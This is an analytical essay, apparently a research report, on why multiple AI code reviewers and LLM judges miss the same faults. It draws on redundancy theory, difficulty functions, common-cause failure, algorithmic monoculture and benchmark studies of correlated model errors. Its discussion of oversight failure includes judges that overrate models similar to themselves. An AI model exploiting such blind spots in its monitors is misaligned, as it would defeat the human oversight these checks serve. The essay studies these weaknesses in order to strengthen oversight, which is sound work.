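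Bunn (2004) pointed out in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that how much these effects matter depends on their size. In Sagan's model of shirking, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each extra guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. If the force succeeds whenever at least one guard does, two guards are 84% effective, four are 76% effective and six are 0% effective. Bunn instead assumed that each extra guard multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85. Five guards then reach about 92%, and effectiveness declines gradually after that. With a multiplier of 0.95, effectiveness rises to nearly 100% and stays there well beyond fifteen guards. Bunn also noted that adding guards can make a force more effective in other ways. For example, a larger force can require two people to be present for any critical task, and guards who expect to win are more likely to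 stand and fight.

No public data could show which curve was right, and Bunn proposed collecting some from mock attacks. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated all three mechanisms instead. In the simulation, infiltration made security fall as guards were added, and shirking worsened the decline. Overcompensation alone did not cause a decline, but it left the system more exposed to infiltration. Such a simulation shows what its assumptions imply but can't confirm them. In a discussion recorded in CISAC's *Insider Threats* (2017), Sagan described his exchange with Bunn as rather theoretical and said it had made them both see how little good empirical work on insider threats existed.

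Sagan's argument does not apply to AI review when any reviewer can block a change and a new reviewer only submits its own verdict. The new reviewer may catch faults or raise false alarms, but it cannot increase escapes. All three of Sagan's mechanisms require the new checker to affect something else, such as the other checkers, the system they protect, or the people who rely on the result. This can happen in AI review if agents read each other's comments before deciding, if a reviewer can edit the code, or if engineers stop reading changes because several agents have already approved them.

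### How uneven difficulty aligns the holes

Even reviewers that never affect each other can miss the same faults. In 1985 two researchers at NASA worked out how often this should happen. Engineers had proposed protecting critical software by having separate teams write versions of a program from one specification and letting the versions vote. Engineers could often assume that hardware parts wear out independently, but software failures come from design mistakes, which different teams can repeat.

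Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, began with the population of programmers who might write the program. They defined a function θ(x), now usually called the difficulty function, as the share of that population whose program would fail on input x. They assumed that the versions are drawn from this population independently and at random, but stressed that drawing versions independently doesn't imply that they fail independently.

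For reviewers, x is a fault and θ(x) is the probability that a randomly chosen reviewer of a given kind misses it. If a team runs one reviewer agent several times with the same base model and prompt, θ(x) is the share of runs in which it misses fault x. On that fault, two separate runs both miss with probability θ(x) × θ(x). The escape rate for two reviewers is the average of this square over all faults, with common faults counting for more than rare ones. Writing E for that average and Var for the variance:

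P(both miss) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

E[θ] is the miss rate of one reviewer, so E[θ]² is the escape rate under independence, and Var(θ) is the excess. Eckhardt and Lee prove that the excess is zero, and failures are independent, if and only if θ is the same for every fault that can occur. Reviewers that miss 90% of every kind of fault would therefore fail independently, while good reviewers with a few weak spots would not.

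In Reason's terms, θ(x) is the probability that a slice has a hole at position x. Even if holes occur independently in each slice, they can line up far more often than they would if every position were equally likely to have one, because some positions have a hole in most slices.

Suppose 20% of faults are hard, and each reviewer misses 90% of the hard faults and 5% of the rest. One reviewer misses 0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 22% of faults. Two reviewers both miss 0.2 × 0.90² + 0.8 × 0.05² = 16.4%, compared with 4.8% if their errors were independent. The difference of 11.6 points is the variance of θ. Dividing it by p(1−p), with p = 0.22, gives an error correlation ρ of 0.67.

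If one reviewer misses a fault, the next is therefore more likely to miss it too. Of the faults the first reviewer misses, 82% are hard, so the second reviewer misses 74.5% of all the faults the first missed. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, explains the same reasoning with two emergency cooling pumps. If one pump has failed to start, conditions are probably harsh, so the other is more likely to fail too. He credits this version of the argument to a 1987 paper by Hughes, who seems not to have known of Eckhardt and Lee's work. In software, he writes, the counterpart of harsh conditions is an input that is hard to program for, such as the readings an aircraft's computer receives while landing in severe wind shear.

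For n reviewers, the escape rate is E[θⁿ]. All five reviewers in the example miss 0.2 × 0.90⁵ + 0.8 × 0.05⁵ = 11.8% of faults, compared with 0.05% if they were independent, so assuming independence underestimates escapes by a factor of more than 200. Nearly all the faults that get past five reviewers are hard ones, and each further reviewer catches only a tenth of them. Bringing escapes below 1% would take 29 reviewers, compared with four if they were independent.

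The benefit of a better reviewer therefore depends heavily on which faults it is better at catching. One improved model might catch all the easy faults but still miss 90% of the hard ones. Another might still miss 5% of the easy faults but only 70% of the hard ones. Each misses 18% of faults overall, so a test of single reviewers would rank them equal. A stack of five would let through 11.8% of faults with the first model, but only 3.4% with the second.

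These figures are averages over random choices of reviewers. With people, a particular group of reviewers could do much better or worse than average, and Littlewood gives this as a reason for caution about any single system. For example, several of the 27 programs in a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson shared faults, so the reliability of a group of three depended on which three it contained. Repeated runs of an AI agent are closer to the random sampling in the model, because every run is a new draw from the same source. If the agent gives the same verdict on a fault every time, θ is either 0 or 1 for each fault, ρ is 1, and extra runs catch no more faults.

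### Pairing different kinds of reviewer

Eckhardt and Lee's reviewers all come from one population, so a fault that is hard for one is hard for all of them. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped this restriction and let each version come from a different development method. Each kind of reviewer then has its own difficulty function. If one reviewer comes from kind A and the other from kind B:

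P(both miss) = E[θ_A × θ_B] = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if the two kinds of reviewer find the same faults hard, zero if the faults that are hard for A are no harder than average for B, and negative if A's hard faults tend to be easy for B. When it is negative, the pair will miss fewer faults on average than if the two reviewers failed independently. Two reviewers of the same kind can't do better than independence, because the covariance is replaced by a variance, which is never negative.

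In the table, the first reviewer is always the one from the example, which misses 90% of the hard faults and 5% of the rest. "Hard" means hard for that reviewer.

| Second reviewer | Misses on the hard 20% | Misses on the rest | Miss rate alone | Escapes from the pair | Escapes under independence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same kind | 90% | 5% | 22% | 16.4% | 4.8% |
| Similar weak spots | 70% | 10% | 22% | 13.0% | 4.8% |
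| Equally weak on everything | 30% | 30% | 30% | 6.6% | 6.6% |
| Opposite weak spots | 10% | 25% | 22% | 2.8% | 4.8% |

The reviewer that misses 30% of every kind of fault is worse alone than a copy of the first reviewer, but replacing the copy with it reduces the share of faults that the pair misses from 16.4% to 6.6%. It catches 70% of the hard faults that the first reviewer misses, while a copy catches 10%. A second reviewer that missed every kind of fault at the same rate would be more useful than a copy if that rate was below 74.5%. A team that picks the two candidates with the best solo scores could easily choose the wrong pair.

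But a machine that flagged 70% of all changes at random would also cut escapes to 6.6%, so any comparison of partners has to count their false alarms too.

Mixing kinds is not always best. In the second row, both reviewers miss 22% of faults, and the mixed pair lets 13.0% escape. Two reviewers of the second kind would let through only 10.6%, because that kind's miss rate varies less across faults. A mixed pair is only guaranteed to let through no more faults than the average of the two matched pairs, which here is 13.5%. This follows from expanding the square in the average of (θ_A − θ_B)², which can't be negative. A team that doesn't know which kind is better loses nothing on average by taking one of each, and it gains whenever the two difficulty functions differ.

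How much they differ in practice is an empirical question. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* states that the covariance between program versions is probably not negative. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini find clear evidence that diverse versions improve reliability, but no agreement about how much. They also note that the reliability of any particular system is still hard to evaluate.

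### A floor under the escape rate

Reliability engineers often use the beta-factor model, which is simpler and needs no difficulty function. In this model, a share β of each component's failure probability p comes from a common cause that disables every component together, and the remaining failures are independent. Littlewood, citing a 1981 review of hardware systems, reports values of β between 0.07 and 0.4.

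Even a modest β makes a large difference. Littlewood describes a system of three components that works if at least two of them work, and that must fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. If the components failed independently, each could fail 18 times in 1,000. With a realistic allowance for common causes, each could fail only about five times, which corresponds to a β of roughly 0.2.

If three reviewers each miss 10% of faults independently and any of them can block, 0.1% of faults escape. With a β of 0.07, at least 0.7% would escape, and with a β of 0.4, at least 4% would. The β range for pumps and valves may not hold for language models, but even a value at the bottom of that range would make the escape rate at least seven times the independent figure.

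A common-shock model states the same idea from the side of the faults. Let a share γ of all faults fool every reviewer, and let each reviewer miss any other fault independently with probability m. (In the beta-factor model, γ is β × p.) With n reviewers:

P(all miss) = γ + (1 − γ) × mⁿ

The second term shrinks towards zero as reviewers are added, but the first doesn't depend on n. No number of reviewers can bring escapes below γ, so γ is an escape floor. In the running case, γ would include any fault that depends on a file none of the reviewers can open.

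Improving individual components may not lower the floor. Littlewood questions the usual assumption that β stays constant as components get better. If extra effort removes only the failures that components have separately, common failures stay as frequent as before, so β rises and the system hardly improves. A new prompt that reduces m could raise every reviewer's benchmark score without changing the escape rate of a large stack. Littlewood found little hard evidence on whether components behave this way.

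The difficulty-function example has no such floor, since each reviewer has a one-in-ten chance of detecting even the hard faults. However, a common-shock model with γ set to 16.0% and m to 7.2% matches the example for one reviewer and for two.

| Reviewers | Escapes if misses are independent | Escapes with 20% hard faults | Escapes with a common shock |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 22% | 22% | 22% |
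| 2 | 4.8% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| 3 | 1.1% | 14.6% | 16.0% |
| 5 | 0.05% | 11.8% | 16.0% |
| 10 | under 0.0001% | 7.0% | 16.0% |
| 20 | under 0.0001% | 2.4% | 16.0% |

The error correlation is 0.67 in both of the last two columns, so, as with majority votes, a team that knows only that figure can't tell which column describes its stack. Going from two reviewers to twenty would remove six-sevenths of the escapes in one column and almost none in the other. Eckhardt and Lee doubted for a related reason that a single correlation coefficient could represent how programs fail together, since the probability of a joint failure probably varies between inputs.

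### What a record of misses cannot show

More reviewers would help to separate those two columns. A test with two interchangeable reviewers measures the averages of θ and θ², a test with five measures the averages up to θ⁵, and the two models differ from the third reviewer onwards. The test also needs enough faults. With 1,000 seeded faults, five reviewers would let through about 118 under one model and 160 under the other, a clear difference. With 100, they would let through about 12 and 16, and chance alone could easily produce that gap. No practical test could distinguish faults that every reviewer misses from faults that 99.9% of them miss, but this distinction hardly matters for a stack of normal size.

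Finding out why the reviewers miss the same faults is harder. The common-shock model is a difficulty function with θ equal to 1 for a share γ of faults and to m for the others. A suitable difficulty function can therefore produce any pattern of misses that a shared cause can. The pattern of misses is not enough to tell whether the faults are hard or the reviewers have something in common that makes them miss those faults, however many reviewers and faults the test includes.

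Suppose a team's reviewers miss 90% of faults involving repeated requests. The faults may be subtle enough that anyone reading the code would tend to overlook them, or the reviewers may be able to spot them but all use a checklist that directs their attention elsewhere. In both cases θ is 0.9. Adding one line to the checklist might solve the second problem, but the first would require another kind of check, such as a test that drops the connection and sends the request twice.

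To tell these apart, the team has to change one thing the reviewers share and run them again on the same faults. If the miss rate on repeated requests falls sharply with a new checklist, the checklist was at least part of the cause. If it stays at 90%, the team can give the reviewers more of the code to read, or try another base model. The team should make each change separately, because a reviewer with a new model, prompt and tools may catch more faults, but the team won't know which change was responsible.

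Repeating the test unchanged is also informative, because some common causes come from the occasion rather than the fault, as with the defective test software in Sion and April's study. If all the reviewers miss a fault on Monday because a shared tool is broken, and most of them catch it on Tuesday, the fault itself was not hard to find. Hughes's model covers this case, since his "environment" includes anything that varies from one occasion to another, even maintenance policy. A test that runs every reviewer once, on one day, does not separate these temporary causes from lasting ones.

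Such experiments can show that a particular shared cause matters, but they can't show that no other shared causes remain. If a fault gets past every combination of model, prompt and tools the team has tried, it may be one that no reviewer of this sort can catch, or the reviewers may still share something that nobody has thought to change.

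## Algorithmic monoculture: why reviewers come to share a model

A team that wants its reviewers to miss different faults can run them on different base models. Yet most AI review of AI-written code on GitHub comes from the same product that wrote the code. One explanation comes from research on hiring, where several decision-makers can each have a good reason to adopt the same algorithm and still make worse decisions as a group.

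### Two firms and one better algorithm

People who worried about algorithmic monoculture usually compared it to farming, where one pest can destroy every field if they all grow the same crop. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed that a shared algorithm can do harm even when nothing unusual happens.

In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Neither firm knows how good the candidates are, so each works from a ranking that contains errors. A firm can use its own human evaluator, whose errors are independent of the other firm's, or an algorithm that is more accurate but gives the same ranking to any firm that uses it. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

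In this invented example, one candidate is excellent and two are ordinary. An evaluator either recognises the excellent candidate and ranks her first, or misjudges her and ranks her last. Human evaluators recognise her 50% of the time, and the algorithm 70%. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring her, averaged over the cases where it hires first and where it hires second.

| | Other firm uses its own evaluator | Other firm uses the algorithm |
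| --- | --- | --- |
| This firm uses its own evaluator | 37.5% | 32.5% |
| This firm uses the algorithm | 52.5% | 35% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But if both use it, each has a 35% chance of hiring the excellent candidate, less than the 37.5% they had with two human evaluators. When the algorithm misjudges her, both firms pass her over, so she gets a job only 70% of the time. With two human evaluators, who have separate chances to recognise her, she gets a job 75% of the time. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which adding a road slows every driver's journey.

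Their theorem requires two conditions. When two equally accurate rankings disagree about who comes first, the top candidate on either list must be better, on average, than that list's second candidate. A firm that hires second must also do better, on average, when the firm that hires first uses a less accurate ranking.

The proof starts with an algorithm that is exactly as accurate as the human evaluators. If one firm uses it, the first condition implies that the other would rather keep its own evaluator. The algorithm is then improved until the other firm has no preference, which in the example happens at 66.7%. If both firms adopt it at this point, each does as well as a firm that keeps its human evaluator against a rival with the algorithm. By the second condition, that is worse than if both firms used human evaluators. Both firms will therefore adopt a slightly better algorithm, even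 though they would do better if both kept their human evaluators. In the example, this happens at any accuracy between 66.7% and 75%.

The losses in the paper's examples are small. With three candidates and normally distributed errors, the firms together do about 4% worse in one case. With three firms and four candidates, each firm's expected benefit falls from about 0.552 to 0.551. Kleinberg and Raghavan also construct cases where sharing changes the total from positive to negative, and others where it does no harm. Under one standard ranking model, sharing makes no difference. With fifteen candidates and errors that are occasionally very large, a firm can do better by copying its rival than by using an equally accurate ranking of its own.

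Later work has been more reassuring about hiring. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds that firms sharing an algorithm can do much better by taking their rivals into account than by simply interviewing the top scorers. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there, but leaves the question open for other models.

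### Shared parts and shared failures

*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) looked at the people whom the algorithms judge. It also widened the definition of monoculture to include systems that share parts but are not identical. Its component-sharing hypothesis is that systems built from the same training data or underlying model tend to fail the same people.

To test it, they divided the observed share of people whom every system fails by the share to expect if the failures were independent:

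Homogenization = P(every system fails) / product of the systems' failure rates

A ratio of 1 means no excess. Two reviewers with an error correlation ρ of 0.5 would have a ratio of 5.5 if each missed 10% of faults, but 2.2 if each missed 30%, so ranking panels by this ratio can give a different order from ranking them by ρ.

Bommasani and colleagues trained simple models on three datasets, including German credit records and US census records. The models had different tasks, such as predicting whether someone had a job and whether the same person had health insurance. In one condition the models were trained on the same people's records, and in the other on separate samples of the same population. Sharing records generally made the models fail the same people more often, with some exceptions. Average error rates were nearly identical in the two conditions, so comparing the models' accuracy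 would not have revealed this difference.

The results for shared models were mixed. In one test, models had to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. Some models started from CLIP, a large pretrained image model, while others learned from the celebrity photographs alone. According to the hypothesis, the models built on CLIP should have failed on the same faces more often, but the models trained from scratch did. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the models trained from scratch all picked up the peculiarities of one narrow dataset, and that CLIP's much broader training protected the others from this.

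Among models that shared a pretrained base, failures coincided more when developers left the base unchanged and trained only a small classifier on top than when they retrained the whole model. This held for both images and text. But a method that left 99.92% of a language model's parameters unchanged produced about as much overlap in failures as full retraining, so the proportion of shared parameters is a poor predictor of that overlap.

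*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites this work as support for the hypothesis, including for shared foundation models, which is more than those experiments showed. The experiments also used much smaller models than today's reviewer agents and gave each model a different task. Two reviewers with different prompts are probably closest to the case where the base model was left unchanged, since a prompt doesn't alter the weights. Tests on language models, such as the error comparisons and hiring simulation that Kim and colleagues later ran, are needed to determine whether the reviewers' errors coincide as much.

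### Why applicants might prefer monoculture

Much of the concern about monoculture in hiring is that one algorithm's mistake could exclude a person from every job. Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, point out that if the number of jobs is fixed, a shared algorithm changes which people go without a job but not how many.

The model has many applicants and many firms. Each firm makes an offer to every applicant whose estimated value exceeds a cutoff, and applicants accept their favourite offer. When firms evaluate applicants separately, an applicant gets a job if at least one firm's estimate exceeds the cutoff. Under monoculture, all firms share one estimate, so an applicant receives offers from every firm or from none, and everyone who gets a job gets their first choice. By this measure, applicants are better off on average under monoculture.

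Monoculture leaves firms worse off. If very large errors are rare enough, separate evaluations work better as the number of firms grows, until almost only the best applicants get jobs, even though each firm's judgement remains poor. A shared evaluation doesn't improve with more firms. Monoculture can make good applicants more likely to get their first choice but less likely to get any job. Applicants who can send many applications gain from separate evaluations because each application is another chance to be rated highly, while under monoculture the extra applications don't help.

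Peng and Garg assume that all firms value the same qualities and that everyone would rather have a match than none. They also say that their results don't address racial or socioeconomic biases that a shared algorithm could spread.

### What carries over to review

Peng and Garg's reassuring argument depends on jobs being scarce, so that if a shared algorithm wrongly rejects one applicant, somebody else gets the job. But a review stack that misses one fault doesn't catch another in its place, so shared errors can increase the total number of faults that escape review. Their argument might apply where engineers have time to read only a fixed number of flags.

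The way separate estimates help firms does have a counterpart in AI review, because a stack in which any reviewer can block a change also acts on the most extreme of several judgements. In the hiring market, competition raises the cutoff and so keeps the number of hires constant. A review team would have to raise the cutoff itself, by requiring stronger evidence for each flag as it added independent reviewers, or false alarms would multiply.

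The arithmetic of the two-firm example applies unchanged to review if we replace the excellent candidate with a fault and let either of two reviewers block. Two agents that use the better model and always give the same verdict catch 70% of faults. Two weaker but independent reviewers catch 75%, and a pair with one of each catches 85%.

Somebody also hired the excellent candidate 85% of the time when only one firm used the algorithm. Firms can't easily settle on that arrangement, because the one with the weaker evaluator has only a 32.5% chance of hiring her. An organisation that chooses both of its reviewers has no such conflict, since it benefits whichever one catches the fault. Kleinberg and Raghavan describe a similar case in which a committee has to hire two people. When their first condition holds, the committee should make its second hire from a new, independent ranking instead of taking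 the second name on the original list.

Using the better model twice can still be the right choice. Repeated runs don't always agree, and if their error correlation were below about 0.29, two runs of the better model would catch more than 85% of faults. The organisation needs to know the correlation before it can tell which pair is better.

An organisation also can't choose the reviewers that other organisations use. Suppose many companies use the same model to review the software libraries they publish. Any kind of fault that the model tends to miss could then get through at all of them and end up in their customers' software. This is closer to the hiring problem, because each company may have chosen the best reviewer for itself and none of them suffers all of the harm.

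### How concentrated the supply is

The overall market for language models has become less concentrated. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) tracks the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of suppliers' percentage market shares. The index fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, as OpenAI's share dropped from 65% to 34%. The four largest suppliers still held 81% of the market. The paper calls the 2026 level "moderately concentrated", but under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

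Dividing the index by 10,000 gives the chance that two randomly chosen units of sales come from the same supplier. That chance fell from 46% to 21%, so if teams picked each reviewer at random in proportion to market share, about four in five pairs of reviewers would come from different suppliers. In public code review, by contrast, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb's counts imply that Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant, was a reviewer on about three-quarters of the AI-written pull requests that received any AI review. Among these pull requests, Copilot reviewed 95.7% of those it had written and Codex reviewed 54.1% of its own, but Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reviewed only 0.5% of its own. These figures compare products rather than base models.

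Developers' use of coding agents is concentrated in a few products, though how concentrated depends on what one counts. In JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers from May to July, 39% used Claude Code at work, 21% Copilot, 16% Codex and 12% Cursor. In January, Claude Code's share was 18% and Codex's was 3%, so such rankings can quickly become outdated.

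Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) attributes 83% of visible agent output on public GitHub to Claude Code and 94% to the top three agents. That count mixes commits with pull requests, and it favours agents that sign their work by default. Codex leads Claude Code by 5.1 million to 4.2 million in the report's count of pull requests that agents opened themselves, although the Claude Code figure is the least certain. Most work in private repositories doesn't appear in either count.

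Many customers buy from several suppliers. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, analysed more than two years of paid requests through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to over 400 models. The average account used more than five models, and 70% of accounts used at least two providers. But people who sign up for such a service probably want a choice of models, and using two providers during that period doesn't show that both checked the same change.

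### Why teams choose the same models

In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, firms come to share an algorithm because it is accurate, and a team without competitors has the same reason to reuse one model. If it tests each candidate reviewer on its own, it will put the best model in every position. Kleinberg and Raghavan simulated five firms hiring in a fixed order. When the shared algorithm was only slightly more accurate than human evaluators, the first firm did best by using it, but the later firms did better with their own judgement. A team could apply the same idea by using the best model for its first reviewer and choosing the second for what it adds to the first.

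*State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter data, found little overall relation between a model's price and how much people use it, though providers of proprietary models could still charge more for critical work. Where price does matter, it can concentrate use on a few cheap models. According to *Agents Write Code Faster, Cheaper*, coding start-ups cut their costs dramatically by using openly available models, and Z.ai's GLM-4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 became favourites. Two inexpensive review products from unrelated companies may therefore run on the same model.

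Integration also discourages teams from adding a second supplier. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that providers use different formats for calling tools, so developers have to write adapters to move an agent from one to another. An agent's stored memory is another obstacle. The work of overcoming these obstacles can grow even as model prices fall. By contrast, a reviewer from the same product as the coding agent may need almost no setup, and Selvanayagam and Ghaleb suggest that some same-product review is simply part of an integrated workflow.

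Even a team that pays for two suppliers may get related models. In distillation, a developer trains one model on another's outputs. In January 2025, DeepSeek openly used the outputs of its R1 model to train smaller models based on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. A distilled model can differ from the original in name, size and architecture and still have learned some of the same mistakes. Developers don't always disclose whose outputs they trained on, so a buyer may only be able to discover the connection by comparing the models' errors.

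## Error overlap in the benchmark records of language models

Many public leaderboards publish every model's answer to every question, so anyone can check whether two models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) did this with two leaderboards. The first, from the model-hosting site Hugging Face, provided answers from 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, most with ten options. The second, Stanford's Helm, provided answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions with four options each. Those 71 models came from 15 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

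They also ran their own test, in which twenty models scored how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions. The researchers scored 450 of the 1,800 pairs by hand for comparison.

### How often wrong answers coincide

Kim and colleagues measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong, which excluded harmless agreement on right answers. Models that picked wrong options at random would agree 12.7% of the time on the Hugging Face questions and 33.3% on Helm. The observed averages were 42.3% and 60%. Every pair of models on Hugging Face exceeded the chance rate, as did 97.5% of pairs on Helm.

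For the résumés, an error was the gap between a model's score and the human score. The errors of two average models from different companies correlated at about 0.65.

Some pairs overlapped far more than this. Two of Meta's Llama models gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions they both got wrong, which is unsurprising, since one is a version of the other that can also read images. But for Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3, the figure was 99.87%, and both were wrong on about 22% of all questions. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two. Such a close match suggests that the two models have a common origin, but doesn't prove it.

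These leaderboard percentages show that when two models are both wrong, they tend to be wrong in the same way, which is a reason to suspect a shared cause. They are not error correlations in the sense of ρ, because they don't measure how often two models go wrong together. A reviewer agent that can only flag a change or pass it has one way to miss a fault, so two reviewers that both miss it always "agree".

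### Company, architecture, size and accuracy

Kim and colleagues then used regression to estimate how much each feature of a pair of models changes their agreement on errors, with the other features held fixed. Coming from the same company added 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on Helm. On the résumés, the company effect was too small to distinguish from zero. A shared base architecture added 7.6 points on Hugging Face, and a difference in size reduced agreement. The Helm regression left out architecture and size because the makers of many Helm models do not disclose them.

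Later studies found even weaker effects of origin. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that models from the same family were not distinguishably more correlated than other models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that AI judges from different providers are about as correlated as judges from one provider.

On Helm, accuracy mattered more for agreement than company did. The regression coefficients imply the following agreement between two models from different companies, which on Hugging Face also have different architectures.

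| Accuracy of the two models | Hugging Face | Helm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both average | 39.8% | 60.2% |
| Both one standard deviation above average | 44.8% | 73.8% |
| Both one standard deviation below average | 39.4% | 51.9% |
| One above and one below | 37.6% | 57.6% |

On Helm, going from two average models to two strong ones raises agreement about six times as much as sharing a company does. The Hugging Face pattern is less clear. Strong pairs agree about five points more than average pairs, but weak pairs agree about as often as average ones, and mixed pairs agree least. Part of the apparent effect of accuracy may therefore come from the two models having similar accuracy. The 60,726 pairs in this regression also carry much less information than the same number of independent observations would, because each model appears in 348 of them.

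Kim and colleagues repeated the analysis with a broader measure, which counts how often two models agree on a wrong answer among all questions that at least one of them got wrong. On Hugging Face, strong and weak pairs scored about the same on this measure. That is consistent with the accuracy effect, because independent errors would make the measure fall as models improve, so a level score means that agreement has grown relative to chance. If errors were independent, two models that each err on half of all questions would both err on 33% of the questions that at least one gets wrong, and two that each err on 30% would both err on 18%.

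### CAPA, a measure that adjusts for accuracy

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, wanted a measure that covers all questions but removes the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. They called it CAPA, for Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement. A language model assigns a probability to each option, and CAPA uses those probabilities instead of only the top choice:

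CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is how often the two models would coincide if each drew its answers at random from its own probabilities. For each question, one multiplies the two models' probabilities for every option and adds the products, and then averages over the questions. For expected agreement, let a₁ and a₂ be the average probability that each model gives to the correct option, and let k be the number of options:

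Expected agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) × average of 1/(k − 1)

The last factor assumes that independent models spread their wrong answers evenly over the wrong options. A CAPA of 0 means two models agree as often as independent models with the same accuracies would. Positive values mean more agreement, and negative values mean less.

Goel and colleagues work through a toy pair of models that answer two questions with two options each.

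| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Chance that they agree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question 1 (A is correct) | 90% A, 10% B | 70% A, 30% B | 0.63 + 0.03 = 0.66 |
| Question 2 (B is correct) | 80% A, 20% B | 60% A, 40% B | 0.48 + 0.08 = 0.56 |

Observed agreement, averaged over the two questions, is 0.61. Model 1 gives the correct option an average probability of (0.9 + 0.2)/2 = 0.55, and model 2's average is also 0.55. Expected agreement is therefore 0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505, and CAPA is (0.61 − 0.505)/(1 − 0.505), or about 0.21. An older measure, error consistency, uses only whether each model's top choice is right or wrong. Both models are right on the first question and wrong on the second, so error consistency is 1, the maximum, and does not reflect how unsure model 2 was.

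CAPA reduces to error consistency when each question has two options and the calculation ignores the models' probabilities. If the two models also have equal error rates, both measures equal ρ. CAPA is therefore closer to what a team needs to know about its reviewers than Kim and colleagues' percentages are.

To see how overlap changes with capability, Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard into five groups by accuracy. They computed each model's average CAPA with models from other developers in its own group. CAPA rose clearly with accuracy on two benchmarks, MMLU-Pro (in all 14 subjects) and BIG-Bench Hard (in most tasks). Comparing models only within a group removes the mixed pairs that complicate the Hugging Face regression.

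The rise was steeper among instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further to follow instructions. The researchers suggest that developers may have used similar data for this training. In a small comparison of models with about seven or eight billion parameters, the instruction-tuned Falcon3 transformer had a CAPA of 0.16 to 0.17 with similar models from Meta and Mistral, compared with 0.02 to 0.04 for the versions without instruction tuning.

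The trend did not appear with one alternative measure, the Jensen–Shannon distance, which compares two models' full probability distributions. Similarity by that measure stayed flat, with a lot of scatter. This is a little puzzling, because the measure does not correct for accuracy, and Goel and colleagues expect accurate models to look closer on it simply because they are right more often.

### Judges that share the errors they grade

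Shared errors matter most when one model judges another's work. Kim and colleagues simulated this by grading models against another model's answers instead of the answer key. Such a judge accepts a wrong answer if it gave the same one, and rejects a right answer to any question it got wrong.

Suppose the judge accepts answers that match its own. It is right on 80% of four-option questions, and the graded model is right on 60%. If their errors were independent and spread evenly across the wrong options, the judge would accept 50.7% of the answers, well below the true 60%. If instead both are wrong on 15% of questions and choose the same wrong option on 60% of those, the judge accepts 64%, which overestimates the model's accuracy. The judges in the study tended to overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company, and to underrate more accurate ones.

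Goel and colleagues set up a more realistic test, with 9 judges and 39 graded models. They chose 8,707 MMLU-Pro questions that make sense without the answer options and asked every model each question twice, as multiple choice and as an open question. They used the multiple-choice answers to calculate each model's accuracy and its CAPA with each judge. Each judge then decided whether the free-text answers were right, using only its own knowledge.

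Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity as measured by CAPA. Some of this correlation is legitimate, because accurate models and accurate judges agree on correct answers. With the graded model's accuracy held constant, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, and was significant for all nine judges. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41% on the multiple-choice version and Llama-3.1-70B had scored 51%.

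This evidence is observational. Nobody tested whether making a judge less similar to a model lowers the score it gives that model, and Goel and colleagues say that reducing similarity without harming the judge's ability is an open problem. The scores may also reflect a preference for a familiar style of answer. Still, the result suggests a risk for same-product code review, because a reviewer that uses the author's base model may accept the author's mistakes as correct.

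### The hiring simulation

Kim and colleagues used their résumé scores to test the theory of monoculture in hiring. Firms ranked applicants in one of five ways: either all firms used the same model, or each used a random model from one company, the latest model from one of the companies, any random model, or a random ranking that ignored the résumés.

In the first test, each firm interviewed the top quarter of its ranking. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants would be expected to get no interviews. When each firm instead used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been poorly suited to the job, since all the firms in a simulated market advertised the same one. Using models from a single company, or only the latest models, raised the share somewhat, but by much less than having every firm use the same model.

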